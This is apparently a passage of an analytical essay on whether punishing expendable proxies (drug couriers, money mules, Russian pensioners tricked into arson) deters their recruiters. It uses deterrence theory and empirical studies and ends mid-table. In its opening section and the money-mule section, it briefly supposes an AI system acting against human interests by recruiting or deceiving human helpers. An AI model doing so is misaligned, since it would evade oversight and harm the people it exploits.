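# Whether punishing expendable human recruits deters those who use them, from drug mules to an AI's helpers

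## How punishment is supposed to deter, and why proxies are a special case

Deterrence is the prevention of crime through fear of punishment. Theories of deterrence usually describe a single offender who wants something, breaks the law to get it and faces the consequences himself. In many crimes, however, the person who commits the act does it for someone else.

A common bank fraud shows the arrangement. A gang abroad telephones a pensioner, poses as her bank and talks her into moving her savings to a new account. The account belongs to a student who has agreed, for a fee, to receive money and send most of it on. When the pensioner complains, the police can trace the student through his bank, but he may know nothing about the gang beyond a username.

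The gang is the recruiter, meaning any person, organisation, state or AI system that gets someone else to carry out an act it wants done. The student is the proxy, who carries out the act and bears the risk of arrest. He is also expendable if his arrest does the gang little harm because he is easy to replace. A court can punish him, but that may not constrain a recruiter whom the court cannot reach. The same doubt applies to punishing drug couriers, attackers who act for a movement, and saboteurs whom a foreign intelligence service hires online.

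An AI system that acted against human interests could hire or persuade people in the same way, and no court can imprison software. If the law could not reach anyone behind the system, its human helpers would be the only people left to punish, and the value of punishing them would depend largely on whether it hindered the AI.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

Prison can prevent crime in two ways. General deterrence means that people avoid an offence because they fear the punishment that others have received. Incapacitation means that imprisonment keeps an offender from committing crimes outside, whether or not it frightens anyone. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called these "example" and "disablement" in *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He ranked example higher because the people tempted to offend far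 outnumber the one offender being punished.

Incapacitation requires no theory of how people think, but its effect depends on how many crimes the prisoner would otherwise have committed, and that number varies enormously. In *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014), a committee of the US National Research Council reported figures from a 1970s survey of inmates. Among Californian prisoners who admitted robbery, the median was about 5 robberies a year, while the most active tenth had committed more than 100. Locking up one of the most active robbers prevents many crimes, but locking up a student who would have lent his account once or twice prevents very few, and the gang can run the next fraud through somebody else's account, much as drug markets replace street dealers after arrests. The committee also pointed out that the standard model of incapacitation counts a crime by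 several people as averted once one of them is in prison. The researchers Marvell and Moody, whom it cites, concluded that this assumption may inflate estimates of the effect by more than a third. The case for punishing expendable proxies therefore has to rest mostly on deterrence.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gave deterrence its standard mathematical form. A person commits an offence, on his account, if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield in some other activity. The expected utility of the offence is

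EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, Y is the income from the offence and U is the value that the person places on income. Y includes what Becker called "psychic" income, so the satisfaction of serving a cause counts along with the cash. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk the expression reduces to Y − pf. Write G for the gain over the best lawful alternative, and the person offends when

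G > p × f

In Becker's model, the decision depends on the probability and severity of punishment as the person perceives them, which may not be accurate. Suppose the gang offers the student £500 more than he could earn honestly in the same time, the true chance of conviction is 1 in 20, and a conviction would be as bad for him as losing £20,000. If he knows the true chance, the expected punishment is £1,000 and he should refuse. If he believes the chance is 1 in 100, the expected punishment is £200 and he accepts. If he thinks he has found an honest job as a payments clerk, his p is zero, so the expected punishment is zero however severe the sentence.

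People's perceptions of punishment do not always match the facts. Robert Apel reviews this research in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* and finds that people are generally but imperfectly aware of the penalties in law, but still respond to changes in enforcement, especially where the behaviour concerns them personally. By contrast, *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) finds that people's rankings of how certain, severe and swift punishments are did not match the actual rankings, even after a correction for measurement error. A parliament can therefore double a sentence without changing the sentence a recruit expects.

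The cost f also differs from person to person. Becker measured the cost of prison as the earnings a prisoner forgoes plus the value he places on his freedom, so the same sentence usually costs less for someone with poor prospects outside. By this measure, recruiters who look for proxies among the poor are choosing the people for whom prison usually costs least.

Becker wrote about offenders who act for themselves. A recruiter who uses a proxy takes the proxy's prison term into account only as far as it raises the fee. A student who lends a gang his bank account, and correctly puts the expected punishment at £1,000, will want at least that much above his honest earnings. If the legislature doubles the sentence, he will want £2,000, and a gang that moves £10,000 through each account can pay it. The penalty works like a tax on hiring, which a recruiter can avoid by deceiving the recruit. Drug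 prices offer some evidence of such a tax. The National Research Council quotes its own earlier report, which found nearly unanimous support for the view that enforcing prohibition raises prices substantially. Yet the prices of most drugs have fallen since the early 1980s, while the rate of imprisonment for drug offences in state prisons rose from 15 to more than 140 per 100,000 people. The Council adds that weaker demand may explain part of the fall.

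### Certainty and severity

Certainty is the chance that an offence leads to capture and punishment, and severity is how harsh the punishment is. Cesare Beccaria, who founded deterrence theory in the eighteenth century, thought certainty deterred more than severity. In *Deterrence* (2017), the criminologist Daniel Nagin draws on his 2013 review to make a narrower claim, that the certainty of being caught is what deters and the severity of the punishment matters much less.

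He bases the point about severity on a few studies with credible comparison groups. Helland and Tabarrok compared Californians with two convictions for serious felonies, who faced at least 25 years for a third, with people who had also stood trial for a second such felony but were convicted of a lesser offence. The threat of the longer sentence reduced arrest rates by about 20 per cent, but Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the cost of such long imprisonment far exceeded the benefit. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect when federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, sought much longer sentences for gun crime. In Florida, Lee and McCrary found that any drop in offending at the eighteenth birthday, when adult courts take over, was too small to distinguish from zero. Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimates of their chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when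 they came of age, but she found no convincing change in the offending they reported.

By contrast, a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. So the penalty has to hurt, but it can be short. Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence may deter, while lengthening an already long one adds little deterrence, possibly none.

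The National Research Council committee reached nearly the same conclusion, calling the extra deterrence from longer sentences "modest at best". But its chapter draws heavily on Nagin's own papers, so this is weaker support than it seems. In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, David Roodman (2017) reanalysed eight studies whose data he could get. He found significant methodological problems in seven, and still concluded that tougher sentences "hardly deter crime". For England and Wales, the Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* reports no robust evidence that more severe sentences add to deterrence.

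In Becker's model, the certainty of punishment (p) deters more than its severity (f) only if offenders like risk, which Becker took the evidence to imply. If they are neutral towards risk, an equal percentage rise in either has the same effect. Nagin offers an explanation for the greater effect of certainty that doesn't require offenders to like risk. Arrest by itself can bring the anger of family and friends and the loss of a job, whatever sentence comes later. This "fear of arrest" should deter a student with a career ahead of him more than a recruit with no standing to lose.

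Nagin also divides the certainty of punishment into four probabilities: that an offender is caught, that someone caught is prosecuted, that someone prosecuted is convicted, and that someone convicted is punished. Almost all the evidence concerns the first. A law that makes prison mandatory after conviction acts on the last, where nobody has shown a deterrent effect.

Even in the research on apprehension, some of the best evidence for deterrence may not apply to proxies who work from home. Nagin argues that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence discourages offenders, and no officer is visibly present when a proxy transfers money between bank accounts. Nagin's most striking example is from September 1944, when German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less.

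These studies mostly deal with people who offend on their own account. The National Research Council notes that most research on criminal sanctions leaves out drug offences, because the United States has no national data series on the overall level of drug crime. Applying the results to couriers or money mules is reasonable, but it is still an inference.

### Bentham's cases

Bentham saw that a threat can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its size. *Cases Unmeet for Punishment* lists six situations in which punishment must be "inefficacious", meaning that it cannot prevent the act:

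- the legislator fixes the penalty only after the act;
- the penalty never comes to the person's notice;
- the person cannot respond to distant threats, because of extreme infancy, insanity or intoxication;
- the person does not know that the act he is about to commit is one the law forbids;
- refusing would expose him to an evil so great that the punishment cannot appear greater;
- his body is not under the control of his will.

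Deceived recruits fit this list well. A student who has never heard that lending out a bank account can be a crime has had no notice of the penalty. A courier who knows he is carrying a suitcase, but not what is hidden under its lining, is in what Bentham called a state of "unconsciousness": he knows what he is doing but not the circumstance that makes it harmful. Bentham's "missupposal" covers the man who believes in some circumstance that would make the act innocent, for instance that he is working undercover for his own country's police. A longer sentence could not have changed any of these decisions, but information might have, and Bentham held that punishment is needless wherever instruction would prevent the offence as effectively and with less harm.

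Most desperate recruits fall outside Bentham's case of the greater evil, which he confined to physical danger and threats from other people. It covers a courier whose family a trafficker has threatened to kill, and arguably someone who would otherwise starve, but not a student who is behind on his rent. Punishment could in principle outweigh the student's need, and whether it does depends on the amounts in Becker's condition.

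Bentham deliberately left committed recruits out of his exemptions from punishment. In a note, he concedes that religion and love of reputation may at times outweigh any punishment a legislator can or will impose. But he denies that they are safe grounds for impunity, because their force varies between times and places and a court cannot reliably establish how strong they were in a given defendant. He says much the same of infancy and intoxication. The threat of punishment may not deter the person, but the law may still have to punish him because the facts are too hard to prove. Deceived proxies raise the same problem of proof. If courts released every courier who claimed ignorance, recruiters would have good reason to teach their couriers to claim it.

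All six cases depend on the mind or body of the person who faces the penalty. None covers an offence that starts with someone else's decision. In such an offence, the threat may deter most of the people who hear it and still leave the recruiter with enough others to recruit.

### Four conditions

Punishing proxies can be expected to constrain a recruiter by deterrence only so far as four conditions hold:

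1. The recruit knows of the penalty and knows that it applies to the job on offer.
2. The penalty, as the recruit perceives it, outweighs the reward or the cause.
3. The recruit is hard to replace.
4. The loss costs the recruiter something, whether in money, time, secrecy or abandoned plans.

What a proxy knows and fears matters only for deterrence, since a deceived or fearless proxy still goes to prison. Replacement and the burden on the recruiter matter for incapacitation too, and they can make a penalty ineffective even if it frightens nearly everybody. Suppose one person in a thousand accepts an offer sent online, and a heavier sentence halves that rate. The recruiter must now send two thousand messages for each proxy. If messages take almost no effort or money to send, the sentence has deterred half of the willing but barely inconvenienced the recruiter. If each approach requires meeting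 in person, with some chance of meeting a police officer, the same sentence has doubled the recruiter's risk.

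## Recruits who do not know what they are doing or what they risk

A threat of punishment deters people only if they believe they risk being punished. A recruiter can therefore defeat the threat by misleading the recruit about the job, for instance by telling a courier that the suitcase holds clothes, even if the actual chance of arrest and the sentence stay the same.

Recruits may not know that the job is a crime, how large the crime is, or what the penalty is, and each kind of ignorance distorts Becker's calculation differently. Someone who thinks the job is lawful, like the student who believes he is a payments clerk, expects no punishment at all. Someone who knows that she is carrying drugs, but not how much, cannot respond to a law that adds years for each kilo. Someone who knows that the job is criminal, but not what sentences the courts impose, has to guess. She may guess too low or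 too high, and if she guesses too high, learning the actual sentences would make her more willing to take the job.

### Drug couriers

The Sentencing Council's *Drug ‘mules’* (2011) describes interviews with twelve women in English prisons for offences connected with importing drugs. Most said they had not known about the drugs. One had agreed to bring a package to Britain for a relative's family, a common favour among Caribbean travellers, and assumed it held seasoning. Customs officers found 700 grams of cocaine in a bottle of pepper sauce. Another carried a seemingly empty laptop bag for a relative, with 500 grams in a hidden compartment. Nobody checked these stories, and the researchers used no strict sampling, so the interviews illustrate how recruiters can deceive a courier but not how often they do.

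Several of the women added that they would have refused if they had known. One, who carried 1.9 kilograms, spoke of the "huge risk of being caught and imprisoned". If she was telling the truth, the threat of prison would have stopped her from carrying drugs knowingly, and her recruiter got around this by lying to her. A longer sentence would have given him more reason to lie. Penalties that deter people from knowingly carrying drugs may therefore lead traffickers to use more unwitting couriers, though the Sentencing Council's researchers did not try to measure this.

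Even couriers who know they are carrying drugs may know little about the load. The criminologist Jennifer Fleetwood spent more than a year visiting prisons in Ecuador, where she interviewed couriers and people who had recruited and managed them. In a 2025 article on the website of City St George's, University of London, she draws on that work to distinguish smugglers who carry their own drugs from mules who carry someone else's. One independent smuggler had packed a few hundred grams of cocaine into a talc bottle. A mule's load belongs to an investor, who decides what to send, where to send it and how to hide it, and the drugs usually reach the mule already packed. Because the investor chooses the load and makes more from five kilos than from one, mules tend to carry much more than independent smugglers do, and courts have long treated quantity as the measure of harm.

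Legislators who make sentences rise with weight give a smuggler a reason to carry less, provided that he chooses the weight. Suppose an extra kilo earns m and adds s to the punishment, both expressed in money, with p again the chance of conviction. A risk-neutral smuggler who owns the drugs adds the kilo only if

m > p × s

An investor who sends a mule collects the money, while the mule serves the sentence. If the drugs are seized, he loses the same amount whether she gets five years or fifteen. A longer sentence for a heavier load could still cost him money if she charged more to carry it, but she can do that only if she knows the weight. If she doesn't, the extra years punish her for a decision she neither made nor could see, and they give him no reason to send less.

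Fleetwood concludes that deterrent sentences "will simply fail to deter", which goes further than her evidence. Her argument holds for the extra years that a heavier load adds to a sentence. But a woman who knows she would be carrying drugs can usually still refuse to travel, and the prospect of prison for carrying any amount may influence her. Fleetwood also did her interviews in prisons, where she would not have met people who were too frightened to go.

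The English interviews complicate the matter of weight. Seven of the women received the following sentences for cocaine, all before the sentencing guideline of 2012:

| Cocaine | Sentence | Plea | What the woman said she knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kg | 7 years | Guilty, early | That she was carrying drugs |
| 5 kg | 6½ years | Guilty, early | That she was carrying drugs |
| 2.68 kg | 8 years | Guilty | Suspected that the cases hid something |
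| 1.9 kg | 7 years | Guilty, early | Searched the case and found nothing |
| 1 kg | 6 years | Guilty, early | That she was carrying drugs, under threat |
| 700 g | 7 years | Guilty, late | Thought it was seasoning |
| 500 g | 9½ years | Not guilty | Thought the laptop bag was empty |

The courier with the lightest load got the longest sentence. The plea seems to have mattered more than the weight, and it worked against the woman with the laptop bag, who denied the charge because she considered herself innocent. Her travelling companion, who had a similar bag, pleaded guilty early, admitted having done it before and got two years less. Seven cases are too few to show how English courts treated weight at the time, but a courier could hardly have worked out from them what she was risking.

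The women had given little thought to the length of a sentence. Those who discussed the penalty knew that smuggling drugs meant prison, but the few who had smuggled knowingly expected to avoid it. One had never heard of anyone getting caught. Another put the chance of arrest, p, at 50/50, but a friend had told her that she could bribe the officials and go home, so she took the penalty, f, to be the price of a bribe.

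### Money mules

A money mule's claim of ignorance is easier to believe, because people move money for relatives and employers every day. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research company Ipsos for the British Home Office, reports a poll of 2,233 people in the UK about three invented cases. Only 18 per cent recognised all three as illegal, and only 12 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 did. In one case, a woman gives an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 and a commission. Of those polled, 37 per cent called this illegal and 36 per cent called it legal.

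The researchers surveyed 208 people who had said they might be willing to move money in this way, 99 of whom reported having done it. They also interviewed nine former mules, none of whom had known that the money came from crime. When the nine thought about risk, they mostly considered whether the person asking would harm them. One weighed the danger of giving bank details to a stranger. Another, who made a single transfer for a colleague, would have refused if they had known it was illegal. In the survey, friends, partners or relatives made the request in 80 per cent of cases, and people tended to see such a transfer as a favour.

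Other mules believed they had found a job. One translated documents for a supposed employer and forwarded payments of £50 to £60, which seemed about right for the work. Any recruiter who can write a convincing advertisement can use this method, and so could an AI agent that hires gig workers.

The nine interviews do not show that most mules are innocent. The researchers excluded anyone facing prosecution, could offer only a charity donation as a reward, and ended up with nine people after 159 initial contacts. Someone who knew what he was doing had little reason to volunteer. The survey was not representative either. It relied on people's own reports of moving money for others, so it may also have counted some harmless favours within families.

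A 2024 report from the University of Central Lancashire and the anti-fraud company We Fight Fraud describes money mules who were more aware that they were doing wrong. Kingston, Cooper and colleagues interviewed six people for it. One, who had started at 15, said he did it out of greed and spent the proceeds on watches and nights out. Two others had watched friends make easy money and said they had not considered the repercussions. Six people are too few to show how common each attitude is. The report also uses the credit agency Experian's records of 72,000 mule accounts, but these cover the age, income and credit history of mules who have been detected, not what they knew.

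The mules were less misinformed about the penalty than they seem. The maximum for money laundering in the UK is 14 years in prison, but Kingston and colleagues write that a mule is more likely to lose his bank account and receive a warning letter from the police. In the Home Office survey, 30 per cent of those who had moved money reported no consequences. A teenager who learned all the facts might raise his estimate of f, the severity of the punishment, and lower his estimate of p, its probability.

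Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2022), in *Understanding cybercrime involvement*, avoided relying on recruits' own claims of ignorance by posing as recruiters. They paid Instagram to show Dutch users aged 18 to 25 one of three advertisements for earning money with a bank card. The first promised a few thousand euros soon, the second said that others had done it before, and the third said that it was completely legal. The researchers could not assign individual users at random, so they assigned postcode areas. Anyone who clicked on "Contact us" reached a page that explained the exercise. About 93,000 accounts saw an advertisement and 906 (about 1 per cent) clicked.

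The claim of legality attracted more clicks than the claim that others had done it. In a first campaign, which aimed to reach as many people as possible, the click rates were 0.27 and 0.16 per cent. In a second, when Instagram targeted people likely to click and showed them the advertisement about four times each, the rates were 2.14 and 1.63 per cent. The promise of riches attracted slightly more clicks than the claim of legality, but the difference was not statistically significant.

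Bekkers and colleagues infer that young people may know little about money muling. The inference is plausible, but they ran no advertisement without a slogan, so the assurance of legality may have attracted people or the mention of others may have put them off. Nor does a click show that someone would have handed over a bank card. The researchers also point out that real recruiters on Instagram rarely claim that the work is legal, perhaps because their followers already know what it involves. If so, the general public may be more ignorant than the people who become mules. Mules may instead lack a sense of the consequences. According to VU Amsterdam, Bekkers found in later research, which included a survey of more than 3,000 young people, that many mules do not realise they will be held responsible for what they did.

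### Russians tricked into arson by telephone

Couriers and mules who plead ignorance have a motive to lie, and researchers usually have only their word. In Russia, the behaviour of some recruits supports their story. Meduza's *Arson by proxy* (2023) describes elderly people who set fire to conscription offices and banks without hiding from police officers or security cameras, as they surely would have done if they had expected punishment.

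Callers persuaded some people to set fire to conscription offices by convincing them that they were helping the authorities. Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025), an investigation by an independent Russian news outlet, describes the deception. A caller poses as a bank employee or an investigator, warns the victim that thieves are after her savings and has her move the money to a "safe" account. Once the money is gone, he invites her to join a secret operation to catch the thieves. He says they are hiding in a conscription office and that a fire will flush them out. The callers appear to work from Ukraine, but Mediazona could not establish who decided they should turn from theft to arson.

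Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old woman in St Petersburg, lit such a fire in August 2023 and went home expecting thanks. When plain-clothes officers knocked at two in the morning, she opened the door calmly because she did not connect the visit with a crime. A military court sentenced her to ten years. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years* (2025) reports that another pensioner in the city also got ten years, for a fire she started while on the phone to a supposed agent of the FSB, Russia's security service.

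Mediazona's figures allow a rough comparison between arsonists who knew what they were doing and those who did not. Attacks by opponents of the war fell from 71 in 2022 to 21 in 2023 and one in 2024. Over the same years, attacks by people whom callers had deceived rose from 6 to 89 and then 92. Courts had punished the protesters severely, with sentences of ten years or more in 24 of the 66 verdicts that Mediazona found. Mediazona suggests that protesters may have been put off because the sentences were so long and the fires did the army so little harm. Deceived arsonists could not weigh the same threat because they did not think it applied to them.

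The comparison is suggestive at best. Opponents of the war may have had other reasons to stop, and the callers may have made more calls. Courts also treated deceived recruits more leniently, with 30 suspended sentences and 13 prison terms among 56 known outcomes. Not every recruit was deceived about everything. The Moscow Times' *Russian Police Arrest 44 Amid Wave of Arson Attacks* (2024) cites the state news agency TASS as reporting that many of those arrested that December were pensioners whom scammers had offered to pay. But payment does not prove that recruits knew they were committing a crime, since Kurbanova's callers had promised her 50,000 roubles as a reward from the state.

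Some callers used the fear of punishment to recruit. In May 2025, according to Russian investigators, callers told a 20-year-old soldier that he had unwittingly sent money to the Ukrainian army. They suggested he burn military equipment to keep the evidence from the police. He set fire to three armoured vehicles and an aircraft, and RBC-Ukraine's *Підпалив літак на Північному флоті* reports that a court sentenced him to 15 years. Callers told another man that investigators had opened a treason case against him and that the file was in the conscription office. A harsher law makes such threats more frightening to recruits like these.

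Russia's Investigative Committee has warned that accomplices face up to life imprisonment even if they were coerced (The Moscow Times, *Russia Saw 40% Surge in Terrorism Cases in 2024*, 2025). The warning might stop someone who already suspects a trick, but someone who believes she is working for the FSB has no reason to think of herself as an accomplice. It is unknown whether the warning has had any effect. Memorial's *More than 10 convictions a day* reports that 38 per cent more people were convicted on terrorism charges in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the total does not separate deceived arsonists from everyone else.

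### Suspicion and warnings

Defenders of punishment can reply that it can influence even recruits who do not know the facts. If everyone knows that smugglers go to prison, a woman whose friend asks her to carry a suitcase has good reason to ask what is in it. She has more reason to ask if courts refuse to excuse careless couriers.

The courier with 1.9 kilograms did ask her friend of 15 years whether the trips involved drugs. The friend said no and showed her a suitcase with nothing suspicious in it. Later the courier searched the case she was to take to Britain and found nothing, because the cocaine was in hidden compartments. One of the money mules in the Home Office study looked up the company offering the job, but the recruiters had cloned a real firm's website. A mule in the Lancashire study asked where the money came from, and a man who phoned every day answered all his questions. A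 Russian sailor who had doubts received a photograph of an order that appeared to come from the head of the Investigative Committee.

All four questioned the recruiter or checked something that the recruiter had prepared. Asking an outsider works better. Jeffreson and colleagues found that advice from friends and family helped some mules see what was happening and get out. Recruiters try to prevent such conversations. The Russian callers forbade their victims to discuss the operation, and had some of them sign a secrecy agreement that threatened prosecution for any breach. They also kept up the pressure, speaking to one 82-year-old woman at least 155 times in nine days. Even when outsiders intervened, they could fail. One woman made petrol bombs in front of her son. He told her that the callers were fraudsters and stood in her way, but she pushed past him.

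These accounts come from people whose suspicions did not stop them, so they leave out everyone who asked a question and walked away. Mediazona notes that most of the callers' victims lose their money and then break off contact before setting any fire. Suspicion protects many people, but nobody has measured how much of it comes from fear of the law rather than ordinary distrust of strangers.

Fear of the law can also keep a recruit quiet after he learns the truth. Professionals told Jeffreson and colleagues that some mules hesitate to come forward because they may lose their bank accounts and do not know whether the authorities will treat them as victims or offenders. A mule who keeps quiet protects the recruiter, because he could have given the police the recruiter's messages and account details.

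Warnings are a more direct way to inform recruits, and Bentham would have preferred them to punishment wherever they worked equally well. The Dutch researchers' first campaign reached 55,160 young people for only about €1,700. It is less clear what a warning should contain, but police officers and others who work with mules told the Home Office researchers that concrete losses impress young people more than the prospect of prosecution. One officer found that pupils who were unconcerned about a criminal record were horrified to hear that they might not get a phone contract.

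Most campaigns measure success by what people know or say afterwards, but Kingston and colleagues describe one that also tested what people did. We Fight Fraud made a crime drama, *Crooks on Campus*, for university students. In a survey before the film, 95 per cent of the students said they would refuse to let a social media contact use their bank account. But when student researchers sent mock recruitment messages to 30 students, 20 submitted their information. When the researchers tried again after the film, only 2 did. Some students also tried to talk one of the researchers out of taking part.

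So large a drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the film may not explain all of it. The company that made the film also ran the test, and the report mentions no control group. Students who had already fallen for one fake message might have been warier of the next even without the film. The report gives no later follow-up, and submitting details is not the same as moving stolen money. Some students may also have refused because they recognized the trick, without thinking about prison. The film dealt with money muling as a whole, so the test can't separate that recognition from fear of the penalty.

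Of the two students who responded again, one spoke English as a second language and told the researchers that she struggled to think critically about messages from friends. The other had already been the victim of a similar fraud, and Kingston and colleagues accept that people like her need a more specialised warning. Past fraud victims may make up a large share of the people recruiters approach. In the Home Office survey, 60 per cent of those who had moved money had been victims of fraud in recent years, compared with 38 per cent of those who were willing to but had not. The Russian callers also recruited mostly people they had just robbed.

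## Recruits who need the money

Many couriers knowingly break the law because they need the money. *Vulnerability discourses and drug mule-work* (Urquiza Haas, 2017) quotes the researcher Tracy Huling, who described the work as "cheap and expendable labour". If the labour is that cheap, a longer sentence may change nothing, because someone who is behind on the rent will take whatever fee is on offer. But prison still makes a poor recruit worse off, as in Becker's condition, so he may want more money for a job that risks five years in prison than for one that risks one.

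If recruits ignore the risk, they will do dangerous jobs for the same money as safe ones, but if they weigh it, they will charge more for the dangerous ones.

### What couriers charged in California

In *The Market for Mules*, Bjerk and Mason (2014) collected evidence on couriers' fees from the statements that federal agents filed in court after finding drugs at official crossings between California and Mexico from mid-2006 to 2010. Each statement gives the type and weight of the drugs, and some also give the fee the courier reported. Of the people arrested, 64 per cent confessed, and 79 per cent of those who confessed named a fee, so a fee is available for 51 per cent of cases.

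Couriers earned a median fee of $1,313 for about a day's work. Roughly ten such trips would bring in the average yearly income on the Mexican side of the border, and about 25 would match the average on the American side. The lowest-paid tenth of couriers earned $505 or less, and the highest-paid tenth earned $3,030 or more.

To see whether risk explained the variation in fees, Bjerk and Mason used the sentence in each case to work out what sentence a courier could expect for each drug and weight. Judges were far more lenient than the statutes suggest, because couriers with little or no criminal record could avoid the mandatory minimum if they cooperated. Couriers with 15 to 50 kilograms of cocaine faced a statutory minimum of ten years but got about four on average. For cocaine and methamphetamine, sentences rose with weight among the smaller loads and then levelled off, and fees levelled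 off at about the same weights.

After accounting for the weight of the load, Bjerk and Mason found that each extra year of expected prison time was associated with about $1,200 more in pay for cocaine couriers and $1,400 more for methamphetamine couriers. Marijuana couriers, who rarely faced much more than a year in prison, were not clearly paid more for longer expected sentences, but they earned about $420 more for an extra 50 kilograms. Bjerk and Mason suggest that dogs and officers find large, strong-smelling loads more easily. If so, marijuana couriers were charging more for a higher chance of arrest, while cocaine and methamphetamine couriers were charging more for longer expected sentences.

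Bjerk and Mason think it unlikely that recruiters paid couriers a share of the load's value, though they cannot rule it out. The value of a load keeps rising almost in proportion to its weight, but the fees for cocaine did not. They found that each extra year of expected prison time made a courier about three percentage points less likely to confess. They infer that most couriers had a rough idea of what they were carrying.

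That is hard to reconcile with the mules who did not know what was in their luggage, let alone how much it weighed. The difference may be that couriers on the Mexican border work in a large market. Officers arrest about 3,000 of them a year at the crossings, and many more get through. A driver in Tijuana can therefore probably ask around about fees and sentences, while a woman who flies to London once, as a favour to a relative, has nobody to ask.

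### The price of a year in prison

The premium allows a rough estimate of how much couriers dislike prison. Suppose a courier is neutral towards risk, and write v for the sum that would just compensate him for a year inside. If his chance of arrest is p, an extra year on the sentence costs him p × v on average, so he will want that much more for the job:

p × v = $1,200

Bjerk and Mason put the chance of arrest at 5 to 10 per cent, which makes v $24,000 at the low end and $12,000 at the high end. They use 7.5 per cent and get $16,000, which is not far above the average yearly income on the Mexican side of the border. That would fit the idea that prison costs people mainly the money they could have earned outside.

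The calculation depends on uncertain estimates of p, however. For cocaine, Bjerk and Mason's estimate is below 5 per cent. They start from official figures for shipments that left South America in 2007, subtract what the authorities seized on the way, and conclude that about 362 tonnes reached the south-western border. Officers there seized 11 tonnes, or 3 per cent. With p at 3 per cent, v rises to $40,000. The 10 per cent figure is based on marijuana and depends on a guess about how much of it crosses in cars.

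The fee a courier asks for also depends on her own estimate of p. The English courier who put her chance of arrest at 50/50 would have asked for an extra $1,200 even if avoiding a year in prison had been worth only $2,400 to her. We can't tell from fees alone whether a courier dreads prison but expects to get through, or minds prison less but expects to be caught.

The premium is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for cocaine of about $50 to $2,400. The $1,200 also can't apply to every year of a sentence. The average cocaine courier faced nearly four years, so at that rate he would have wanted over $4,000 for the risk alone, but the average fee for cocaine was $2,207. Even if the whole fee was payment for risk, couriers received only about $600 for each year of the expected sentence. With p between 5 and 10 per cent, v is then only $6,000 to $12,000. A study of bail in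 Philadelphia in the 1980s, which Bjerk and Mason cite, found that defendants would have paid about $1,500 for 90 days of freedom, a similar rate of about $6,000 a year.

The data also cover only couriers whom officers caught, and experienced couriers may have earned more. Nobody could check the fees that suspects reported. Courts did not punish people more for earning a higher fee, so suspects had little reason to lie, but some may not have known that. Bjerk and Mason compared different loads under the same law, so they could not see what happened to fees when the law changed. Recruiters may also have paid more to move cocaine partly because they wanted drivers who would not steal it.

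The court files also don't record debts or income, so Bjerk and Mason could not test whether the poorest couriers charged least. They did find that American and Mexican citizens were paid about the same, though Americans might be expected to charge more if lost earnings set the price. Perhaps only Americans with poor prospects took the work, since a recruiter has no reason to pay an American extra for a drive that a Mexican will do for less.

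On balance, these couriers seem to have charged for risk, although not much. They were not too desperate to care about the sentence.

### A tax on the recruiter

When couriers demand more pay for more risk, a longer sentence raises a recruiter's costs, but how much that hinders him depends on what he earns from a load. Bjerk and Mason used mid-level drug prices to estimate the value of the cocaine and marijuana loads. Among couriers with minimal criminal records whose files they could match, the median load was worth $34,179 and the mean $54,267. An extra $1,200 in pay is 3.5 per cent of the median load's value.

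The share must be even smaller for cocaine. Most of the loads behind that median were marijuana, which is worth far less per kilogram, while the $1,200 comes from cocaine and methamphetamine. The median cocaine load weighed 22 kilograms, so adding a year to the courier's sentence would raise the cost by about 5 cents per gram.

Even much longer sentences would add little to what recruiters have to pay. If judges had given these cocaine couriers the full ten years instead of about four, the extra six years at $1,200 each would have added $7,200 to a courier's pay, or 33 cents a gram. The couriers in the data faced much shorter sentences than ten years, so the estimate may not hold for sentences that long, and some people who would risk four years might refuse to risk ten at any price. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a recruiter could pay the difference and carry on.

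The state spends heavily to impose this tax. If officers catch one courier in 20, each extra year actually served in prison adds $24,000 to the fees recruiters pay. That amount is spread over 20 loads, worth nearly $700,000 in total at the median value.

The tax would add more per gram to small loads. A courier who flies with one kilogram of cocaine and charges the same $1,200 adds $1.20 to the cost of each gram, over 20 times as much as the driver with 22 kilograms. This gives recruiters another reason to send mules with heavy suitcases, unless sentences rise with weight and the mules know how much they are carrying.

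Bjerk and Mason point out that catching more couriers hurts the recruiter in two ways. He loses more drugs, and he has to pay the remaining couriers more because their risk has gone up. Longer sentences only raise couriers' pay, which is one argument for spending money on searches, such as the checks at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, before prison places.

### Shorter sentences in England and Wales

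If long sentences deter couriers, shorter ones should increase their number. This can be tested in England and Wales, where the Sentencing Council introduced a guideline in February 2012 that was meant to reduce sentences for drug mules. Courts had based sentences mainly on the weight of the drugs, but now they also had to consider the offender's role.

Fleetwood's *Sentencing reform for drug trafficking in England and Wales* gives the new starting points for about one kilogram of cocaine or heroin as 11 years for a leading role, eight for a significant role and six for a lesser role, the category the Council intended for mules. A guilty plea could reduce the sentence by up to a third. In the 1990s, the average sentence for importing less than five kilograms of a Class A drug, such as cocaine or heroin, was almost eight years.

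In *Shorter sentences for drug mules*, Fleetwood, Radcliffe and Stevens analysed court records from before and after the change. The following figures are for importing or exporting Class A drugs. The yearly averages up to 2011 come from Fleetwood's own paper.

| Year | Prison sentences | Average length | Share under five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 528 | 90.7 months | 26% |
| 2010 | 397 | 86.2 months | 31% |
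| 2011 | 426 | 90.5 months | 33% |
| 2012 | 340 | 72.3 months | 57% |
| 2013 | 278 | 85.2 months | 57% |

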